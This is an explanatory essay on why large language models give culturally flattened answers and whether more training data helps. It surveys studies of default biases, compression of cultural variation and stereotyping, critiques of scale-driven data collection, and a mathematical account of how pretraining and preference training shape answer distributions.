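# Why large language models give flattened, context-independent answers, and whether more data fixes it

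## What a flattened answer is, and how a chatbot learns to give one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people all over the world ask them questions whose best answer depends on where the asker lives. If a student in Lagos, a retired teacher in Osaka and a shopkeeper in Lima each asked "What values shape family life?", a chatbot might give them all much the same list of love, mutual respect, open communication and time together. That list is accurate but leaves out a great deal in a place where grown children owe their parents a share of their wages, or where a marriage joins two households as much as two people. A context-sensitive reply would use any clues in the conversation about the asker's surroundings. Without such clues, it would describe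 how family life differs between societies or ask which society the person had in mind.

The all-purpose list is a flattened answer, meaning one that varies less with the asker's culture, place or language than the correct or locally appropriate answer does. A single reply therefore can't show whether a chatbot flattens its answers. That requires collecting replies for many places and comparing how much they vary with how much people vary.

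### Four different failures

Writers on the subject use "flattening", "homogenization" and "erasure" loosely, for faults that may have different causes and fixes. The simplest fault is giving everybody the answer of one dominant culture. A model's default answer is the one it gives when the question names no culture or place. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) measured defaults with questions of fact such as "What is the emergency phone number?" It put 44 such questions to 32 models in 12 languages and checked the replies against correct answers for 49 regions. Some countries share the American answer, so in languages other than English an unbiased model would be expected to give it in 26 percent of replies, but the tested models gave it in 50 percent. In 17.5 percent of replies the models added the American answer to a correct local one, and in 6.5 percent they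 gave it instead.

A model that does this may still have the right cultural knowledge, meaning the facts about a society that it can state when asked about that society. As Mor-Lan and colleagues point out, a model that can state the Indonesian drinking age may still give the American one when answering a question in Indonesian. People outside the dominant culture therefore have to add details, such as their country, to get better-fitting answers. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three models' responses fitted the norms of English-speaking countries better than those of other countries by 20 to 22 points, even when the prompt stated a relevant local value. The gap shrank to between 5.8 and 7.3 points only when the prompt also named the country. Defaults do vary somewhat with language, and *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that general requests for advice get culturally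 different answers in different languages.

When the prompt names the society, models err in a different way, by underestimating how much societies differ. This is called compression, and researchers measure it by dividing the spread of a model's estimates across societies by the spread in human data. If the average rating of some behavior has a standard deviation of one point across countries, and the model's estimates have a standard deviation of half a point, the ratio is 0.5. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found ratios just below 0.5 in four recent models.

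A model can also lose the variety within a society. Some survey researchers hope to save money by giving a model a respondent's age, education, politics and so on, and having it fill in the questionnaire as that person would. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 42 questions from the European Social Survey, using 685 real respondents in each of 30 countries. Within a country, the simulated answers spread only about 60 percent as widely as the real ones. They were also almost unrelated to individuals' real answers. The median correlation stayed below 0.03, whereas a simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. Adding the country's name to gender and age raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but further personal detail brought no consistent gain.

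Both of Wang's models were small and dated from 2024, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems. But *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) supports the same general conclusion, finding that models consistently overestimate how common the main opinion is within a subgroup. The task itself may be part of the problem, because models describe the range of opinion in a group better than they simulate it, according to research reviewed in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026).

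Another kind of flattened answer is caricature, in which a society gets its own answer but that answer is a stereotype. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from omission in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*. They had a model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities and asked crowdworkers to mark the themes. Descriptions of African cities mentioned culture (art, architecture, museums, language) less often than those of European or American cities, and the economy more often than those of any other continent. They also collected 280 pieces of travel advice, which included no cities in West, East or Central Africa and suggested South Asian cities mainly to people who said they liked spirituality. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) found the same stereotyping when it assigned models a nationality. One response attributed frustration at a quarrel with a spouse over a new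 house to the "cultural and family expectations" that make heated discussions common in India.

It helps to distinguish these faults because fixing one can leave another unchanged. In Wang's data, adding the country's name made the simulated national averages track the real ones much better, but the match with individual respondents was near zero with or without it. Caricatures also differ from country to country, perhaps more than the real populations do, so a model that produces them may score well on a test that rewards differences between countries.

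### Questions with one right answer

A model should give the same answer in every setting when the right answer is the same everywhere. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park et al., 2025) contrasts mathematical reasoning, which does not depend on the setting, with hate speech detection, which does because norms differ. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites a finding that 28 percent of the questions in Global MMLU, a multilingual set of exam-style questions for comparing models, require culturally sensitive knowledge. Most of the rest have the same right answer in every language, so a model that answered them differently in Hindi and English would be wrong in at least one of the two.

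Many questions mix the two. A fever is the same temperature in Paris and Chicago, but a Parisian needs the number in Celsius and a Chicagoan needs it in Fahrenheit. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) builds its main test on such cases, because each country sets its own units and currency. For example, a user who mentions buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac has given a clue that the answer should be in Celsius. The study found that models can infer the cultural context from such clues but fail to apply it when they respond.

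Mwesigwa (2025) suggests in *Against 'softmaxing' culture* that evaluators begin by asking "when is culture?" rather than what it is. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu argued that all cultures have some things in common, because otherwise people could not communicate across them. Mwesigwa accepts this. The hard part is relating what is common to what is particular. On that view, affection and respect might belong in every answer about family life, and the chatbot's mistake is to leave out what is particular to each culture.

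### What it does to users

The effects extend to people's own writing. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English, covering a favorite food, a favorite public figure, a favorite festival and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A random 65 of them (36 Indians and 29 Americans) saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. For the Indian writers, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale with a maximum of 1. A classifier guessing the writer's country was right 90.6 percent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 percent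 with them. On the emails alone, which offer few clues such as dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Writers within each country also became more alike, so part of the change is a general loss of variety. But Indians with suggestions moved toward unaided American writing more than Americans moved toward unaided Indian writing (standardized effects of 0.22 and 0.12, both small). For example, accounts of Diwali written with suggestions left out the worship of the goddess Laxmi and described "joyous celebrations" instead. It is much less clear whether suggestions changed people's choice of subject, since 3 of 24 Indians picked Christmas without them and 5 of 36 with them. A larger, later study, *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026), found that models removed about 10 percent of the cultural markers in regional varieties of English across 22,350 outputs. The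 loss was almost twice as large for honorifics and other politeness forms as for vocabulary.

*Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI users by Cohere, a company that builds language models. The survey got 81 responses from more than 22 countries. Creative writing, translation and written communication topped the list of tasks people would use AI for more often if it had better cultural awareness, with local information, legal matters and health questions further down. About 38 percent scored AI's understanding of their culture below 5 out of 10, and 63 percent said it had violated their cultural norms at least once. One respondent in Egypt asked for the average cost of a wedding and got figures unrelated to local prices. Cohere recruited volunteers through social media and research circles, and half of them worked in technology, so the survey is better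 evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does.

### From web text to chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and any of them could in principle teach it to flatten its answers. Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the token that came next a little more probable, and repeats this across an enormous corpus. A function called the softmax turns the model's raw scores into probabilities. Mwesigwa takes the phrase "softmaxing culture" from it to describe how frequent expressions prevail and rare ones fade. Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet learned to act as an assistant.

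Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In preference training, people or other models rate competing answers, and developers adjust the model to give answers more like the higher-rated ones. Reasoning training, the newest addition, uses long step-by-step solutions, mostly to problems in mathematics, science and code. A habit of giving all-purpose answers might come from the balance of the web text, from example answers written for no one in particular, or from raters who prefer safe generalities.

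The leading companies keep most of their training data private, but public datasets give a rough idea of how much each stage of training uses. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) examines at least one dataset for each stage. CulturaX, a collection of cleaned web pages for pretraining, holds 7.18 billion documents. Dolci Instruct, for supervised fine-tuning, has 2.15 million examples; UltraFeedback, for preference training, has about 64,000; and OpenThoughts, for reasoning, has 114,000. Explicitly cultural material makes up a much smaller share of these post-training sets than of the web pages.

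The case for collecting more text rests largely on scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's measured performance to its data, size or computing power. A common form is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the average error in predicting unseen text, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the error that would remain however large both became. Researchers estimate the other constants from a series of training runs. With $\beta$ near 0.3, a typical value, doubling the text removes about a fifth of the last term. Gains of this kind are reliable enough for companies to plan around them. But $D$ counts tokens wherever they come from. The formula has no term for composition, meaning the shares of a dataset that come from or describe each language, place and community, and critics of large-scale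 collection press exactly this point. $L$ is also an average, so it can fall steadily while predictions about a small country hardly improve.

### Countries and languages as stand-ins for culture

Web pages and users aren't labeled by culture, so researchers work with proxies. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) lists the usual ones: nationality, religion or ethnicity to mark the boundaries between cultures, and knowledge of foods, values or norms to represent their content. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 375 papers and concluded that makers of cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies than on frameworks from social science.

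International surveys report results by country, so country is the natural unit for studies of cultural alignment, which measure how closely a model's expressed values or judgments match those of a given population. Language has the advantage of being present in every message, as *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) observes, while users usually don't mention details such as their health system. The same paper shows how much context language alone leaves out. A medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who all live with different clinical norms and resources. Mor-Lan and colleagues count 29 countries where French is an official language. In Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture*, the Brazilian technology researcher Fabro Steibel says a user in Senegal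 is likely to get content filtered through French and colonial history.

Countries are a poor fit in a different way. Nigeria alone has roughly 500 languages. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 cultural benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and objected that they equate nations with cultures and let single annotators speak for whole populations. They note that anthropologists see culture as something people do in particular situations and argue about, which a table of national averages cannot show.

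Country-level studies can still be useful. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends reading proxies as "partial windows". Comparing national averages can reveal an American default or compression, but it can't detect lost variety within a country, and a model that had only learned each nation's stereotype could do well on it.

### Five things "more data" can mean

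People who propose more data as the remedy may have any of five things in mind.

1. More of the same web text. The corpus grows and its composition stays put, as when a developer adds further crawls in the style of CulturaX.
2. More languages. Developers add new languages or raise the share of low-resource languages, those with little digital text available for training. The Indian government's BharatGen project trained a model called Param 1 on data that was 25 percent Indic-language text; Communications of the ACM puts the usual share in large mainstream models at about 0.01 percent.
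3. More text about neglected places, in whatever language. An English history of Dakar counts here, and a Wolof translation of an American car manual does not. CultureAtlas, one of the projects that Pawar and colleagues survey, assembles descriptions of cultures from Wikipedia-based sources.
4. More cultural examples or ratings in post-training. The Aya Dataset, with 204,000 entries from a multilingual community of volunteers, supplies examples for supervised fine-tuning, and PRISM supplies some 8,000 crowdsourced conversations for preference training.
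5. Labels that record where a text belongs. These need not add any new text. Sahu and colleagues attached tags for culture, place, language and topic to 5.6 million existing samples. Even a place tag involves a choice: theirs records the location a text describes, which can differ from the location where somebody wrote it.

Real projects tend to combine these. A team that adds a large body of Hindi web pages gets more Hindi, more text about India and more text overall. If its model then answers questions about Indian weddings better, the team cannot tell from that result alone which of the three caused the improvement.

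## The argument that collecting data at scale removes context

Developers who want a larger corpus usually gather the text first and ask where it came from later, if at all. Critics argue that this removes the context a model would need to give different answers to people in different places, and that gathering more text the same way can't restore it. They mainly object to collecting more of the same web text, but some also doubt that datasets about particular cultures would help.

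### Scale thinking

The broadest version of the criticism is about how technology companies grow. Hanna and Park (2020), in *Against Scale*, use the name "scale thinking" for the Silicon Valley conviction that a good system is one that can expand without changing its basic parts. The first of its three tenets is that scalability is a moral good, because a system that serves more people with fewer resources wastes less. The second is that building such a system requires quantifying human observations and experiences on a common measure. The third is that growth comes from identifying a few measurable core elements and working on those.

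People become interchangeable under these rules because a system can add users without a redesign only if they all fit the same template. Hanna and Park compare this to the shipping container, which needs only a pickup point and a destination. People who don't fit the template have to adapt or go without. They cite a case from the media scholar Safiya Noble, in which the owner of a salon for Black customers had to go through extensive steps to appear on the review site Yelp. Her customers hesitated to "check in" there because they already felt watched. Hanna and Park's counterexample is Bed-Stuy Strong, a mutual aid network in Brooklyn during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its volunteer developers built tools to find out how recipients differed, such as who was elderly or had children at home, and fitted the help to them.

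Hanna and Park don't discuss language models, but pretraining fits their description because scaling laws count every token alike. Still, a system that treats all inputs alike can produce varied outputs. A model trained with the same procedure on every token continues a French recipe differently from an English contract because the surrounding words differ. Whether it also distinguishes Dakar from Paris depends partly on what the corpus contains about each.

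### Who gets into a web corpus

In a section titled "Size Doesn't Guarantee Diversity," *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that people are left out at every stage between the writing of text and the finished corpus. Internet users are younger than the world's population and more likely to live in rich countries. The sites that developers favor have even less varied users. OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Platforms also drive some people away. Twitter, for example, suspended users who had received death threats while leaving the senders' accounts active. Groups that set up their own forums, such as older people blogging about age discrimination, attract fewer links, so crawlers are less likely to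 find them.

Filtering removes more text. The makers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a widely used web dataset, threw out every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them sexual. That probably removed much pornography and some hate speech. Bender and colleagues argue that it must also have removed some writing by and for LGBTQ people, although they didn't measure how much.

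Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, had already examined WebText, the corpus OpenAI built for GPT-2. It held 8 million documents, and the main test for including a page was that the Reddit post linking to it had at least three net upvotes. This test also influenced the data for GPT-3, because OpenAI chose web pages using a classifier trained to pick out those that most resembled Wikipedia, a collection of books, and the pages linked from Reddit.

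Jo and Gebru call this "laissez-faire" collection and contrast it with the "interventionist" practice of archives. An archive starts with a mission statement that names the people or subjects whose records it will collect. Its staff turn the statement into a collection policy, judge each source against that policy and record their decisions. In community archives, the people documented do more of this work themselves. On the platform Mukurtu, Indigenous communities upload their own material, label it in their own vocabulary and decide who may see it. Jo and Gebru also outline a dataset to complement WebText, made up of American English from people who rarely write online. Its collectors would record oral histories and send kits to rural and multi-ethnic neighborhoods.

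Early intervention matters because a dataset inherits biases before anyone samples from it. Some are historical, where the records accurately reflect an unequal society, as when they contain few women presidents. Others are representational, where the digital record departs from the world. For instance, social stigma makes photographs of women's faces scarce in the United Arab Emirates, and Gestapo officers burned their files at the end of the Second World War, so reweighting the surviving data can't recover what those files contained.

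Jo and Gebru concede that curation costs far more per document than crawling, and that it gives curators power over what gets remembered. But they argue that having several layers of reviewers spreads this power more widely than having a single engineer compile a dataset.

The claim about diversity is correct if it refers to each community's share of the data. If a community writes one in every 10,000 pages that a crawler finds, it will still write one in 10,000 when the crawl is ten times larger. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that more data has not brought more equal representation. English is the first language of about 5 percent of people, but it accounted for 93 percent of GPT-3's training data. The number of pages from the small community does grow, however, from 100,000 in a crawl of a billion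 pages to a million in a crawl of ten billion. What a model learns about a community may depend on the community's share of the corpus, the amount of text, or both, and *Stochastic Parrots* reports no experiment that distinguishes these possibilities.

Bender and colleagues also warn of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers collect more text than they could describe afterward. They recommend budgeting for documentation and collecting only as much text as the budget covers. Automatic tags like those of Sahu and colleagues have made the problem less hopeless than it looked in 2021, but a text often contains no clue to who wrote it or for whom.

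### Whose standards a score reflects

A corpus could leave many people out and still produce a model that gets better for everyone. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, ask how anybody would know. They distinguish two quantities:

$$\mu^*(\mathcal{U}, \pi(\mathcal{D})) \quad \text{and} \quad \mu(U, \pi(\mathcal{D}))$$

Here $\pi(\mathcal{D})$ is a model trained on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The starred quantity is the true quality of the model's output for a population $\mathcal{U}$ doing some task, which usually can't be observed. The unstarred quantity is a metric computed on data from a sample $U$ of that population. For software that suggests words as people type, true quality might be how much it helps them write, and the metric might be how long they take or how many suggestions they accept. Researchers fit scaling laws to the metric, but the claim that larger datasets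 make better models is about true quality.

The argument that follows has four steps:

1. A metric reflects who is in the evaluation data.
2. The number of groups in the evaluation data grows with its size.
3. Groups can hold incompatible standards for a good answer.
4. The risk that a metric conflicts with some group's standards therefore grows with the size of the data.

Step 1 is mostly arithmetic. If each group $g$ supplies a share $w_g$ of the test items and the model scores $\mu_g$ on them, the overall score is

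$$\mu = \sum_g w_g\,\mu_g$$

Suppose one group supplies 95 percent of the items and another supplies 5 percent. A change that raises the larger group's score by 10 points and lowers the smaller group's by 20 still increases the overall score by 8.5 points. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) provides empirical support, finding that switching the validation data can change which of two pretraining corpora appears to improve models faster.

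Step 2 is statistical, and it holds under random sampling. If a group makes up one in 10,000 of a population, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of including any of its members, and a sample of 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance. This requires every group to have some chance of selection, which Diaz and Madaio assume for the sake of argument. But they also list people whom web corpora may miss entirely, such as communities that rely on radio and people whose phone use leaves no public web pages. A bigger difficulty is that the step concerns evaluation data, while researchers fitting a scaling law commonly enlarge the training data and keep the test fixed, so no new groups enter it. The worry then is that a chatbot's users become more varied as it spreads while the test stays the same.

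Step 3 requires that groups have different standards, and the evidence for this is strong. The Moral Machine experiment asked millions of people in 233 countries and territories whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone, and their preferences varied substantially between cultures. Research on India found that algorithmic fairness there involves caste and religion, but fairness measures inspired by American anti-discrimination law were not built to capture these. Whether different standards are incompatible, however, is a conceptual question, because they conflict only if one answer has to satisfy everybody. A chatbot that could recognize its users might be blunt only with those who like bluntness. Step 3 is therefore most convincing for default answers and for models that already give flattened answers.

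If the earlier steps hold, the chance of at least one conflict must rise with the number of groups. How much harm results is an empirical question. Diaz and Madaio appeal to Goodhart's law, which says that optimizing a stand-in measure can damage the thing it stands for, and draw an analogy with languages competing for a multilingual model's limited capacity. Most of the evidence they cite for harm comes from studies of model size, in which larger models produced more toxic text or less truthful answers. One study that did vary the data found that image models trained on a larger dataset were more likely to label Black people's faces as criminals. But Diaz and Madaio observe that such research has mostly changed the task while keeping the same kind of metric, so it doesn't test what happens when groups disagree about quality.

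Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, come closer to a direct test because they compare models' predictions with each population's own answers. They had 85 models predict responses to the World Values Survey. The models had 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, shared one design and were trained on one web corpus. The researchers used populations from 17 countries and territories, subdivided by sex, age, education, class, religiosity and urban or rural residence. Prediction error fell steadily as computing power rose, which explained 85 percent of the differences between models. After adding 35 larger models, the researchers concluded that progress was slower and less reliable for populations with little presence in English web text.

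These results count against a strong reading of Diaz and Madaio, on which scale would make models worse for neglected groups. They support a weaker one. The fitted curves have the form

$$\log L \approx \beta \log C + \alpha$$

where $L$ is the error, $C$ is computing power and $\beta$ is a negative slope. If two populations follow such curves with different slopes, both errors shrink, but the ratio between them moves steadily against the population with the shallower slope. The test has limits of its own. Agreement with survey answers is only one standard of quality, and the training runs enlarged the models and the amount of text together.

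The four-step argument is about whether a rising score means rising quality, so even if it is sound, it does not show that answers become flatter. A model could serve a group worse while its answers became more varied, for example by replacing a bland account of the group's weddings with a vivid stereotype. It could also move closer to every country's survey answers and still underestimate how much countries differ.

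### Culture as something people do

Some critics would find even a perfectly balanced corpus inadequate. In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) object to treating cultural alignment as a matter of collecting ever more "cultural data". They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a twitch and a wink, which are the same movement of the eyelid, but only someone who understands the situation can tell them apart. They also liken culture to a fractal, which shows new detail at every magnification, so no amount of data would describe it completely. Mwesigwa adds that trying to define a culture in a dataset risks stereotyping the people it describes. Yet most of the prominent benchmarks that AlKhamissi and colleagues reviewed treat culture as a set of facts or of attitudes that a survey can capture.

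*Culture is Not Trivia* uses linguistics to explain the stereotyping. When somebody calls a fizzy drink "pop", the word is evidence that the speaker comes from the American Midwest. Once people notice the pattern, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes folklore that they can repeat, perform or mock. Such folklore may persist after the way people live has changed. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and fond of sports, an image that comes from the city's immigrant industrial workers, although many residents now work in hospitals and universities. Text *about* a culture is largely a record of such folklore. The paper therefore concludes that projects which mine the web for statements of the form "in this group, people believe that" can learn only stereotypes. It cites CultureAtlas as one such project.

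*Confusing the Map for the Territory*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that more categories wouldn't necessarily help, because somebody has to choose them. Social media platforms have classed the Arabic word "shaheed" (martyr) as harmful and censored it, though Arabic speakers also use it for people who die of illness. Someone trying to diversify an image dataset may likewise end up with photographs taken by tourists.

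This objection is much stronger against databases of cultural facts than against ordinary text. When siblings in Accra argue on a forum about who should pay for a parent's funeral, they are practicing their culture, not explaining it to an outsider. A large crawl can contain both kinds of writing. *Culture is Not Trivia* recommends studying comment threads in which people assert and contest norms, together with the votes that show how others reacted. A crawl that saves only the words would lose the votes. Orlowski and colleagues also call for data, if it is high-quality and comes from a clearly defined context. These critics want text to be collected along with its context. They argue from theory and examples, and none of them reports an experiment in which a model was trained on more and more text and failed to learn.

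### The case for scale

Defenders of scale can apply Diaz and Madaio's sampling arithmetic for evaluation data to training data, where it means that a larger corpus will contain more rare contexts. The clearest evidence is a Google DeepMind study, *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, in which Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion pairs of images and text. Performance had nearly stopped improving on many common Western-centric tests, but it improved more substantially on tests of cultural diversity, and it also improved for low-resource languages. A developer who watched only the standard tests would have stopped collecting data too early. The study also supports the critics' concern about filtering, because automatic quality filters could reduce the cultural diversity of the data. The models matched images with text,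 so the study doesn't show how more data would affect a chatbot's answers.

A second advantage is transfer, in which a model applies what it learned in one language to another. Bender and colleagues themselves report that a model trained on 104 languages did better on basic language tasks in four low-resource languages than single-language models trained on comparable amounts of text. They also cite a survey in which single-language models with extra text or more specialized designs generally beat the multilingual one. Critics can add that transfer may carry over the wrong things. A model that uses grammar learned from English to write better Indonesian might also wrongly give the American drinking age to someone asking about Indonesia.

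The most direct reply to this argument is that much of the context is still in the text. A page quoting prices in naira is probably Nigerian, even if nobody labeled it, and a model that uses such clues predicts the next word better. In *DialectLLM* (2026), larger models were better at recognizing which dialect of English a conversation was in, until the gains leveled off among the largest. Even the largest models remained biased toward well-documented dialects. Claude Opus 4.1, since superseded, identified Canadian English correctly in only 33 percent of conversations and mistook it for American English in 31 percent. Recognizing context is also not enough, given the earlier finding that models often fail to apply the cultural context they have inferred.

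Ziems and colleagues connect their results to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods backed by more computation tend to beat methods built on human expertise. They found it surprising that models could learn so much about social behavior from web text in which many cultural contexts are scarce. The critics' best answer is that some knowledge never reached the web. A model can infer an unlabeled context from clues, but crawling the web can't supply a funeral custom that people discuss only in person or on local radio. Somebody has to go and record it, as Jo and Gebru propose.

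### The risk of guessing wrong

A model that infers context well can still do harm by acting on it. *Culture is Not Trivia* distinguishes the goal of adapting to a culture from that of discerning when adaptation is welcome, and finds that the two often conflict. Some people want software to understand their dialect but not to reply in it. If a chatbot chose its advice based on the ethnic origin of a user's name, many users would call that stereotyping. Even a model that correctly guesses someone's country learns little about the person, as the near-zero match between simulated and real survey respondents suggested. Categories that matter in one country also don't always matter in another. The novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie has written that in Nigeria she was Igbo and Roman Catholic, and had never needed to think of herself as Black.

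On this view, an all-purpose answer is sometimes the respectful one, but it can also rest on a guess about the user. A chatbot that gives the American emergency number to someone writing in Indonesian has assumed, probably wrongly, that the user is in the United States. Some guesses are also riskier than others: switching to Celsius because of a clue stereotypes nobody, while assuming that a user defers to her parents might. *Culture is Not Trivia* therefore suggests that developers aim for localization, which means deciding for each application who its users are and what should change for them. A recipe app could offer local substitutes for ingredients, while a health service might do better to make no assumptions about its patients.

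When a chatbot has few clues about the context of a question, it can ask the user for more. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a hypothetical system that responds to a question about saris by asking which kinds the user wants to learn about. The system could offer that choice only if it had learned from data that records several perspectives on the sari.

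## What the mathematics of training predicts when context is unstated

When a question leaves out its context, a chatbot can ask for it, guess it, or give an answer meant for everybody. Which it tends to do depends partly on what its training rewards. Suppose somebody asks what to bring to a wedding, and the custom differs between three contexts. In A, guests choose something from the couple's gift list (answer *a*), in B they bring cash in an envelope (*b*), and in C they bring food for the feast (*c*). Of the documents answering this question, 70 percent come from A, 20 percent from B and 10 percent from C, and none of them mentions where it comes from.

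### Prediction keeps the proportions of the text

Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. If the possible answers have true frequencies $p_i$ and the model gives them probabilities $q_i$, the average penalty is $-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$, which is smallest when every $q_i$ equals $p_i$. On the wedding question, the average penalty is 0.80 if the model matches the true frequencies of 70, 20 and 10 percent, 1.10 if it gives all three answers equal probability, and 1.40 if it puts 98 percent on *a* and 1 percent on each of the others. So prediction alone doesn't push a model to give everyone the majority's answer.

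The best predictor takes a weighted average over contexts:

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question}) = \sum_{k} p(k\mid\text{question})\; p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question}, k)$$

Here $k$ stands for a context. The first factor is the probability that text containing the question comes from that context, and the second is how often each answer occurs there. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used a formula of this kind to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The paper assumed that the model fits its training data exactly, which real models only approximate.

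A hundred times more text with the same mix of contexts does not change the result, because each context keeps its share. The model only estimates the same proportions more precisely. The penalty of 0.80 is therefore part of the constant $E$ in the scaling law, and only information about the context can reduce it.

This model varies its answers at random, so a person in C gets *c* one time in ten, the same as a person in A. Rebalancing the text to equal thirds would raise that chance to one in three, but the answer would still not depend on who is asking. If users come from the three contexts in the same proportions as the text, a model that always answers *a* would also score higher on an ordinary accuracy test. Its answer suits 70 percent of users, while answers drawn at random from the 70/20/10 mixture suit the user 54 percent of the time.

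### More text helps once the context is known

The second factor in the formula behaves differently. Suppose that documents from C disagree a little, with 80 percent recommending food and the rest something else. An estimate of that share from $n$ documents has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

which is 4 percentage points for 100 documents and 0.4 points for 10,000. A hundredfold larger crawl therefore gives a much better picture of weddings in C to anyone who mentions C. This is one way that a model could have the right cultural knowledge and still give the wrong default, as with the Indonesian drinking age.

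Users don't have to name the context, because clues also change the weights. Suppose 30 percent of people asking from C mention a certain dish, compared with 1 percent of people asking from A or B. When a question mentions the dish, the weight on C rises from 10 to 77 percent. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to 99 percent. Xie and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified model of text, in which the right context dominates as examples accumulate in the prompt, provided the contexts are different enough. A model has to learn which clues go with which place, so a larger crawl should help here too.

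### How preference training can sharpen the mixture

Preference training usually balances two aims. The model should give answers that score well with raters, and it should not move too far from where it started. In symbols, the training program looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, KL measures how far the new model has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The solution is

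$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

so training keeps the starting probabilities and tilts them by the scores, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) puts it. If raters liked *a*, *b* and *c* equally, the tilt would cancel and the model would still answer 70/20/10.

Raters may not be so neutral. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people systematically prefer familiar text, and they call this typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The paper uses the starting model's own probabilities as a stand-in for familiarity and writes the score as

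$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (A noise term that is the same for every answer drops out.) Substituting this into the solution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If the three answers are equally useful and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2. Squaring 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rescaling them to sum to 1 turns a 70/20/10 split into about 91/7/2. The bias is in the ratings themselves, so it would remain even if the developers estimated the scores perfectly.

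To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* took 6,874 pairs of answers from the public dataset HelpSteer, choosing pairs in which raters had given both answers the same mark for correctness. The answer that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher mark for helpfulness. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models. An increase of two standard deviations in typicality, from rather untypical to rather typical, raised an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness mark by 17 to 19 percentage points.

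These estimates are good evidence that the bias exists, but not of how much it sharpens a model's answers. They use the log-probability averaged over the tokens of each answer, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 gives an exponent of 6.7 for a one-token answer. For a 100-token answer, the same preference per token gives an exponent of only about 1.06. Typicality bias could therefore matter a lot when a chatbot names a dish or a city but very little when it writes a page of advice, unless $\beta$ is much smaller. The stand-in for familiarity may also fail for some raters, since people who grew up in C have presumably heard more about food for the feast than about gift lists, regardless of what is on the web.

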